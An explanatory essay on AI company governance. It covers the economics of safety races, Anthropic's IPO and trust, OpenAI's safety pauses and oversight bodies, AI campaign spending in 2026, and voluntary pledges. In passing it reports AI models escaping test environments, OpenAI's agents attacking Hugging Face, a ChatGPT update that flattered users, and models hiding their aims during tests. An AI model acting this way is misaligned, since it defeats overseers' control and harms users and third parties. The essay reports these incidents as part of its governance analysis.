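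Some safety work makes models more useful, but developers would do that work anyway. Trying to make a model more useful can also make it less safe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, partly because the company had given too much weight to users' approval. The work most relevant to preventing a catastrophe, such as spending weeks checking whether a model hides its aims during tests, seems more likely to cost developers money than to earn it. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a month and customers won't wait for it, an extra month of testing costs up to $1 billion in revenue.

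### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 10. Each can be careful, which costs 2, or careless. Each careless developer causes accidents with an expected cost of 2 to itself and 2 to its rival, perhaps because the public blames the whole industry. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one is careless, it releases its models sooner and takes 8 of the 10.

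| Choices | Developer's profit | Profit if buyers punish carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Developer careless, rival careful | 8 − 2 = 6 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Developer careful, rival careless | 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 | 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 |
| Both careless | 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

Without punishment, a developer earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does. It earns 6 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of −2 if the rival is careless. Both developers therefore cut corners and earn 1 each, though they would earn 3 each if both were careful. Jones sees this prisoner's dilemma in the AI race. If buyers avoid a lone careless developer, so that it takes only 4 of the market, a careful developer earns 3 instead of 2 against a careful rival and 2 instead of 1 against a careless one, so both choose to be careful.

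Care can be profitable even if buyers aren't very strict. It costs a developer 2, the same as the developer's own accidents would, so care is profitable whenever a lone careless developer would get less than half the market. But this depends on how often buyers notice carelessness. If they notice with probability $q$, and the careless developer gets 4 when they do and 8 when they don't, its expected share is $8 - 4q$, which is below 5 only if $q$ is above 75%. Buyers might well notice that often when a model deletes their files, but they are unlikely to notice that a developer skipped a test for hidden aims.

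The game also leaves out everyone except the two developers, so the numbers in the table would stay the same even if their accidents cost the public another 50.

Caution can be profitable in the long run even if buyers don't notice it. Suppose the developers play the game every year, can see what the other did, and stay careful until one of them cheats, after which both are careless for good. Cheating gains 3 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. At a discount rate of 10%, those losses are worth 20 today, so neither cheats. But if the race has more than about a 34% chance of ending each year, for instance because one developer gets too far ahead for the other to catch up, the later losses are worth less than 3 and cheating is more profitable.

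Anthropic seems to think that a race like this is possible. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will slow its development only if the whole industry does. A developer would behave this way if it wanted both itself and its rival to be careful but expected the rival to cheat.

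*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI developers must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that the leading companies might be close to a pact. Later that month their companies signed the White House Accord, whose terms Basu sums up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord calls for controls and audits.

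### Is safety why Anthropic grew?

Anthropic is the natural test of whether a reputation for safety wins customers. At the company's stock market debut on 19 November, Amodei said "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue grew by 47% from the previous quarter, but operating expenses grew by 65%, and a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million loss. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations.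 Without that charge, its operating profit would have been about $1.4 billion.

Safety did not necessarily cause this growth. Demand for AI rose across the industry, and Anthropic was also known for models that were good at programming. A developer with a strong safety record and a strong programming model could grow this fast even if every customer chose only on quality and price.

The slowdown in Anthropic's growth is more informative. Mowshowitz attributes it mainly to models that users liked less than Anthropic's earlier ones or OpenAI's Astra, and also to Fable's data retention rules. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, yet Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI. If customers chose mainly on reputation for safety, Anthropic should have gained ground. The comparison is rough, since many customers have contracts they can't leave within weeks and Anthropic had also disclosed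 escapes from testing. Price seems to matter too. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the two quarters, which Nolan suggests may reflect competition.

There is little direct evidence on why customers choose a supplier. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists programming first among the attractions of Anthropic's models, citing surveys in which Anthropic held 42–54% of companies' AI programming work, against about 21% for OpenAI. It also says the company's legal structure and published safety research appeal to regulated industries. That is plausible for a bank whose compliance staff must approve each supplier, but the page is weak evidence because it was written to interest investors in the shares. Researchers could get better evidence by showing purchasing managers pairs of imaginary suppliers whose price, accuracy and safety record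 vary at random, and measuring how much extra they would pay for a better safety record.

Even a customer that cares about safety may want only the kind that protects its own business, which is the kind safety start-ups sell. The claims firm might pay a safer supplier 20 cents more per claim, or $2 million a year, for fewer leaked medical records, but not for a slightly lower risk of a global catastrophe. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists ways a safety failure could hurt Anthropic's investors, including lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers. These risks give the company a reason to avoid failures that people can see and trace back to it.

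### What investors bought

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu, citing Reuters. Investors still bought a record $81.3 billion of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, although US share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows.

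This doesn't show that investors value caution. A first-day rise means buyers wanted the shares at more than the offer price, possibly because revenue was growing. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because a public benefit corporation must balance their interests against its mission. Anthropic put little emphasis on what caution might cost investors. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

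Anthropic's spending commitments also make caution more expensive. The company has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the third quarter's pace, the total equals about 13 years of revenue, and the $70 billion is slightly more than one year's. If a safety problem took models that earn 25% of its revenue off the market for three months, Anthropic would lose about $4 billion in sales, and about $17.5 billion of its commitments would still fall due.

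Anthropic could afford that, as it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale. It is harder to know whether it would accept the loss. Managers who have promised to pay for data centres years ahead need revenue to keep growing, and a delay now costs billions, far more than it would have cost a small research company.

### What OpenAI's caution cost

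OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains its strongest models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Staff must also make an evidence-based case that a model is safe.

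The cost depends mostly on what the computers did in the meantime. Suppose the computers reserved for training cost $50 million a day (an invented figure). Leaving them idle for 11 days would cost $550 million, but if two-thirds could serve customers instead, the loss would be about $180 million. OpenAI's owners would bear that loss, including the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the business and would bear about a quarter of it. Customers would also lose if they had to wait longer for a better model.

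OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its place among the leaders. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra second. But an 11-day pause is too short to show what a six-month pause would do, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have ranked first without the pause.

The September pause is also an odd example of caution, because it followed an incident. The executives' earlier decision to go ahead without the closer monitoring that two employees had asked for is a better test. The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If closer monitoring would have prevented the incidents and caused less delay than that, caution would have been better for business. This is probably the best evidence in OpenAI's history for the long-run claim, though outsiders can't check whether monitoring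 would have met those conditions.

OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public. Altman told *Fortune* that the company would not do so in 2026 because, "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment". He said that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that weren't obviously in its shareholders' interest. But safety was not the only reason. Ma notes that the company was already leaning towards a delay in June, and that a main consideration then was that SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled after listing.

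The delay may have cost OpenAI little. By late September the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Employees and early investors who wanted to sell their shares probably lost more, since they missed the chance to sell on a public market. Staying private also removes some of the pressure to meet quarterly targets, though it doesn't make any model safer.

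### Who can overrule the investors

Both companies have a body that is meant to protect the mission when profit conflicts with it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Its share of the business | None | 26% |
| Directors it appoints | Four of seven | All |
| Explicit power to halt a release | None apparent | Yes, through its safety committee |
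| Can others remove it? | Yes | No |

Anthropic's trust is designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who advised on the trust, describes how it would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. The trust now has that power, but a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

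Early critics doubted that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and objected that Anthropic hadn't published the terms. The prospectus gives more detail, which answers part of the objection. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They are less likely than outside investors to care only about profit, but many of them own a lot of shares.

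The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he hadn't seen any explicit rule requiring management to let the board decide what to do about a dangerous model. The four directors appointed by the trust could presumably dismiss a chief executive who ignored them, but they would have to learn of the danger in time and agree on what the mission requires. Experts told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

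OpenAI's foundation has stronger oversight powers on paper. A memorandum with California's attorney general lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. But day to day, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has reduced the overlap a little. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September, attends meetings of the business's board without a vote.

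### Ben & Jerry's risk

People usually worry that such guardians will do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much and harm both the investors and the mission (*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard Law School Forum, May 2026).

The name comes from an ice cream maker. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence, because they thought selling there conflicted with the mission. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, so the directors' decision ended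 up securing the sales they had tried to stop.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, and about 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board gave way within days and most of its members left. Several safety-minded researchers later started competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that the board nearly wiped out the investors and may have made OpenAI less safe. They think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk. They consider Anthropic's guardians less likely to cause such a crisis because of what they call a "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of shareholders dismiss the guardians.

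The risk is real, but two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the OpenAI case is disputed. Fried and Reiter say the board acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons", but an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. Ben & Jerry's directors also settled their disputes with Unilever in private for about two decades before 2021, and nobody can count what they achieved that way.

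Shareholders have the most reason to use a kill switch when a safety decision costs them the most money. Suppose a trust blocks a model that would earn shareholders $100 billion, to avoid a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Shareholders would gain by dismissing the trust even if it was right. OpenAI's experience also suggests that employees matter as much as shareholders. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without the staff. A board or trust that wants to stop a release needs to persuade the people who build the models, preferably before a crisis.

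### Can a company's own governance contain a catastrophe?

Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who also criticised the universal-owner argument, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2023 about OpenAI's crisis. According to Board Agenda's summary, he argued that a company serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of both investors and executives. Unusual corporate structures struggle to do this because the pursuit of profit gradually weakens them, which Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift". Making directors independent isn't enough either, since someone with no stake in profit may also have no strong reason to pursue the mission. In his view, the best private hope is to make safety profitable, but only governments can regulate catastrophic risks in the long run, because if AI became uncontrollable it would be too late for any board to "pull the plug".

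Tallarita also wanted boards to have more "cognitive distance" from AI developers. The board that dismissed Altman included many AI experts and might have been too close to those developers to judge the risks well. A board of ordinary business people could have the same problem if it comes to see the risks as the executives do.

Much of what has happened since fits the argument. OpenAI's safety committee gained the power to require changes to safety procedures in October 2025, yet the company's models still broke out of their test environments the following summer. It is unclear whether the employees' warnings ever reached the committee. The pauses count somewhat against Tallarita's argument, because they show that a developer can stop work on its most capable models. But OpenAI's engineers could still control the models it stopped, and Tallarita is concerned about models that engineers can't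 control. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a November interview with Frazier (2026), Tallarita was still discussing what would make safety commitments last when they conflict with profit.

Governments have done only part of what Tallarita asked. California now regulates the largest developers, but the White House Accord leaves the companies to police themselves. As a middle course, Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. OpenAI's committee is an argument for involving the state, because its power to halt a release comes from the terms on which California's attorney general agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring. Anthropic made no such deal and doesn't appear to have given its trust the same power.

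## What companies say and do in public debate about AI

Legislators can't write good rules for AI without knowing where it fails, what it costs and which jobs it changes. Companies have much of that information, and they also stand to gain or lose money from the rules. A board therefore has to decide which positions its company should take in public and how actively to promote them.

### Six forms of influence

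The costs in this table are guesses for a company about the size of the claims firm, with $400 million in revenue.

| Form | Cost | Who sees it | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing evidence, such as error rates | $50,000–200,000, plus legal risk | Everyone | CFO and chief lawyer |
| Testimony to legislators | A few weeks of executives' and lawyers' time | Everyone, if the hearing is public | Chief executive |
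| Work on technical standards | $300,000 a year for a specialist | Mostly other specialists | Head of risk, who reports yearly to the board |
| Joint statements | Little to sign, possibly a lot to carry out | Everyone | Chief executive, or the board if the promise costs money |
| Lobbying | $250,000 a year for an outside firm | Officials, while the public sees only summaries | A board committee that sets the budget and the positions |
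| Campaign spending | No upper limit | Voters see the advertisements, but often not the donors | The full board |

Signing a joint statement can commit a company to more spending than it expects. If the claims firm signs one that promises outside testing of every AI system it uses, and it has 12 systems that each cost $100,000 a year to test, keeping the promise will cost $1.2 million a year. Helping to write standards gets less attention than a speech but can matter for longer, because regulators and customers often treat a standard as the definition of good practice.

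In the US, companies that lobby Congress must report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they lobbied on, but they don't have to report what they said. A trade association may also use a member's fees to lobby for something the member opposes in public.

American companies can't give money to candidates for federal office. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling in 2010, however, most have been able to fund super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Federal contractors and nationally chartered banks can't fund super PACs. Donors who want to stay anonymous can give to certain nonprofits instead.

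Executives can also donate their own money, and the public may not distinguish those gifts from the company's. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the biggest donors to a network of super PACs called Leading the Future. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) describes the network as "OpenAI-Linked". A board can at least ask executives to tell it about large political gifts in advance.

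### What deployers can tell governments

The best reason for companies to speak publicly is that those using AI have information nobody else has. The claims firm knows how often its AI wrongly refuses a claim, how much it costs to check the AI's work and how many jobs have changed. Governments mostly have to ask companies for such information, as three central banks did when they helped to survey nearly 6,000 firms about AI and productivity.

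In *200 days into the frontier* (2026), JPMorganChase shares its experience as a deployer of AI. It warns that AI is speeding up the discovery of security flaws and the automation of attacks, while repairs lag behind. Figures on how long repairs take, which a large bank can collect from its own systems, would be even more useful to a legislator deciding how quickly companies must fix serious flaws.

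Companies prefer to publish good news. Suppose 100 companies try AI on the same task, and it works at 50 and fails at 50. If 40 of the successful companies publish their results and only five of the others do, 89% of the published results are successes. Even if every company tells the truth, a legislator who reads all 45 results will think AI works far more reliably than it does.

A company can reduce this bias by announcing what it will measure before it knows the result. For failures it would rather hide, a confidential channel may work better. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and other aviation workers, and it publishes the lessons without naming the people involved. A similar system for AI would let the claims firm report a batch of wrongful refusals without giving competitors material to use against it in their marketing.

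### Strine's argument

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks companies should have much less influence over the rules. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) starts with products such as tobacco, asbestos and opioids, which companies sold at a profit. Their shareholders often kept gains that never went towards repairing the damage. Strine thinks competition makes this worse, because even well-meaning companies cut corners when nobody enforces the rules, just as footballers commit more fouls under a weak referee.

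Society therefore needs outside regulation, but companies can use their money to weaken it. Large companies have far more to spend on politics than ordinary people do, and the money belongs to investors who may not share the managers' views. Those investors are also citizens whom AI could harm. Strine concludes that "humans must set the rules, not corporations."

Strine would restore limits on corporate political spending. A supermajority of shareholders would have to approve a company's spending plan, companies could not give to partisan committees, and boards would have to confirm that recipients' views fit the company's stated ethics. The last requirement addresses companies that advertise their climate goals while paying to block climate policy, and he sees similar behaviour in technology. Britain already has a weaker version of the shareholder vote. Companies there generally need shareholders'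 approval before giving more than £5,000 a year to political causes.

One reply is that if scrupulous companies stay silent, legislators will hear only from less scrupulous ones. This is a good reason to testify or publish data, both of which Strine's proposals would still allow, but a weaker reason to fund campaigns, because legislators learn nothing about AI from a donation.

Another reply is that some corporate money supports regulation. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of stronger safeguards, including rules that would bind Anthropic itself. Strine's reasoning still applies to that money. If Congress passes good rules because one AI developer outspent another, it could drop them when the spending reverses. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) likewise counts donations from both sides, together more than $180 million, as attempts by a small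 group to get the policies it prefers. (The centre campaigns for tighter limits on political money.)

Support for regulation can also be self-interested. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep competitors out. If a compulsory test costs $5 million per model, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue to test one model, while a start-up with $20 million spends 25%. The large developer might welcome the test even if it found no faults.

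A rule that helps incumbents can still be worth having. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it comes from a start-up with little revenue. Legislators can exempt models too weak to be dangerous, or fund start-ups' tests with a levy on large developers. A large developer that supports testing but opposes both measures probably wants the rule partly because it hurts competitors.

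### What campaign money achieved in 2026

The US elections of November 2026 were the first large test of campaign spending on AI. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to a tracker cited by Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses a different tracker that gives $72.3 million and divides the groups roughly like this:

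| Groups | Main donors | Aim | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides the states' | Lost the three competitive races it picked |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit) | Binding rules for AI developers | Its Democrats won, and its Republicans mostly lost |
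| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI companies' money a liability for candidates | All 11 of their targets lost |

The groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million for the other side. Leading the Future's most expensive competitive race was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" during the race.

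Gage warns that the effect of spending by the groups in the last row is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. Their results therefore don't show that they had found a winning method. The two groups had ten targets between them, counting the one candidate on both lists once. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First's results also followed party lines, although it supported stronger safeguards in both parties.

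Earlier research makes it more likely that party mattered more than money. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate was that these have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. They found that campaigns were more able to persuade voters in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

The most expensive AI contest was a primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target but did not get an opponent of regulation elected. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI.

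Boards should also be wary of a campaign group's win rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that reported winning 92% of its races. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million supported candidates who lost. White argues that such groups get much of their power from legislators' fear of them, so losing competitive races also reduces their influence in Congress. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

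Donors can't always tell where their money goes, either. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. The advertisements may have little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement, and another that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A company that funded both could offend customers in both parties.

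Suppose a company would gain $50 million if Congress passed a light-touch AI law. A $1 million donation would pay for itself only if it made the law at least two percentage points more likely, and it would have been little more than 1% of what the AI groups spent. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the side that wanted such a law now faces a Congress that looks much more likely to pass strong AI legislation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

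Voters were more decisive about data centres than about AI candidates, and voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the capacity US developers plan to add. The transformer maker would probably do better to spend its money on talking to the towns where its data-centre customers want to build than on a Senate race.

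### The Paris Call and earlier pledges

On 9 November 2026, six days after the elections, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies as signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The US and China didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta, although both companies had signed the White House Accord in September.

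The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to creating a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) lists Macron's other two priorities as faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers. Stanciuc reports that companies also promised ways to shut models down, and outside testing "where appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken its promise.

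All ten companies make or distribute AI, and none is a bank, hospital or manufacturer that mainly uses it. Companies that use AI could still benefit from the incident alerts if these reach customers as well as governments and other developers. The claims firm could ask its supplier to promise it these alerts in their contract, which it could enforce in court.

Research on earlier pledges suggests that companies keep some promises and neglect others. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises made to the Biden administration. The average score was a little over 50%. For protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The scores count only what companies had disclosed, so some may have protected their models without saying so. At a summit in Seoul in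 2024, developers made a more precise promise, to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit in February 2025. Several missed the deadline, and the promise was precise enough for anyone to see which ones had.

The chemical industry has been making voluntary safety pledges for longer than the AI industry. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, American chemical companies set up a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care. King and Lenox (2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. The programme had no penalties at the time, and they suggest that poor performers joined to improve their image. If a board wants others to believe its AI pledge, the pledge should therefore include a deadline, a measure of progress and the name of an outsider who will check it.

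### An alliance that began outside the AI industry

Companies that depend on AI can also organise among themselves. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure launched in February 2026 with nine members, including JPMorganChase, AT&T, Mastercard and Southern Company, an energy supplier. It grew out of an older group of banks, energy firms and telecommunications companies. Cybersecurity Dive's *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (2026) explains that cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency had made the companies less confident that the government would help them in a crisis.

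The alliance planned to map how each industry depends on the others, agree on who decides what in a national emergency, support the government against attackers and advise policymakers. A power company, a bank and a phone network each know which failures would stop them working, but none knows the whole chain of dependencies. A government can't easily collect this kind of evidence for itself.

In August, JPMorganChase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was trying to unite American companies around a common approach to AI risk, according to Almazora (2026), in *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking*. In September, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) named Dimon as chair and announced that it had grown to nearly fifty companies. Its aims now include finding and fixing security weaknesses that language models create or expose, making open-source software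 safer, and "advancing sound public policy".

By then Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had joined the alliance, which had previously been made up of companies outside the AI industry. All four make money when other companies use more AI. They bring knowledge that a power company lacks but also have an interest in what the alliance tells Congress about AI. Google, Microsoft, Cisco, ExxonMobil and NextEra, all alliance members, also belong to a separate group that lobbies for more energy and friendlier regulation for AI, according to *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies*. A company can sincerely want both secure infrastructure and faster construction, but the two can conflict, so a smaller member should know whether the alliance can take a position without its consent.

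Members of the alliance also face a legal risk. The Trump administration abolished a council that had let companies and officials meet privately without antitrust concerns. Members can share details of an attack, but they might break competition law if they agreed to boycott an AI supplier. The alliance was still setting up its working groups in May, so it is too early to judge it by results.

### Does anyone listen to executives?

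Dimon has also compared buying AI for cyber defence to buying fire extinguishers from arsonists, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs*. Remarks like this get attention, but few researchers have measured whether executives change anyone's mind about AI, and the best evidence on executives' influence concerns other subjects.

In *Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism*, Chatterji and Toffel (2019) ran experiments in which some participants read that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, opposed an Indiana law that critics said would allow discrimination against gay people. Cook's statement reduced support for the law about as much as similar statements from politicians did. It also made participants, mainly those who already supported same-sex marriage, more willing to buy Apple products. Hou and Poliquin (2023) used mobile phone data to study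 shop visits after chief executives called for gun control. Customers' reactions differed between liberal and conservative areas and soon faded.

A statement about AI testing would probably affect sales less, because fewer customers have strong feelings about it. Executives therefore have little evidence that speaking about AI will increase sales. Such statements may mainly affect legislators, who are more likely to care whether the speaker knows the subject.

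### Four tests for a public position

Before a company takes a position, its board can ask four questions.

Boards can ask whether a company would accept a rule it supports if it were bound by that rule, because a company can easily support a duty that falls only on others.

**Does the company's private lobbying match its public words?** In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of its AI Act, and had argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. These positions may be compatible, since a company can want strict rules for future models and lighter ones for GPT-3. But people who had heard only his testimony could easily have misjudged what OpenAI wanted.

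**Does it disclose its interest?** Readers need to know what the company would gain or lose, including through its investments and loans.

**Does it separate evidence from forecasts?** A company's report that its AI wrongly refused 80 claims last month is evidence, but a chief executive's statement that AI will destroy half of all office jobs is a forecast, and the speaker's rank doesn't make it more accurate.

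Suppose a campaign asks a bank to support mandatory outside testing of advanced AI models. The bank spends $200 million a year on renting these models. It expects the rule to raise prices by 1%, adding $2 million a year to its bill, but to save it $3 million a year on its own tests, for a net gain of $1 million. The bank found 40 serious faults in the models last year and thinks a standard test would have caught 12 of them. Now suppose the bank also owns $2 billion of shares in a large developer.

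| Test | The bank only rents models | The bank also owns part of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Would it accept the rule? | Yes, if it would also let outsiders test its own loan software | The same, and it should support a version that doesn't favour large developers |
| Does its lobbying match? | Only if its trade association isn't seeking an exemption for banks | It must also check what the developer is lobbying for |
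| Does it disclose its interest? | It publishes the $1 million estimate | It publishes the shareholding and how the rule might affect it |
| Is evidence separate from forecasts? | It reports the 12 faults, and calls the claim that testing prevents catastrophes a judgment | The same, with an outsider checking the count |

The bank that only rents models can sign if it passes these tests. It would gain little, has useful evidence, and would bear some of the cost. If it wants an exemption for its own software, it should explain why, for example because bank supervisors already examine that software.

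The shares change the answer because they could easily matter more than everything else. If the rule drove out smaller competitors and raised the developer's value by 2%, the bank would gain $40 million, as much as it would gain in 40 years from renting models under the rule. If the rule instead delayed the developer's next model and lowered the developer's value by 2%, the bank would lose $40 million. The bank's support for the rule would be more convincing in the second case, because it would be arguing against its own interest.

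Outsiders can't easily tell which case applies, and the bank may not know either. It should keep the people who manage the shares away from the decision and publish its data on faults whatever it decides. It should then ask whether it would still support the rule if large developers had to pay for start-ups' tests. If so, it can sign and disclose the shares. If not, it should leave its name off the campaign and let legislators use the data.
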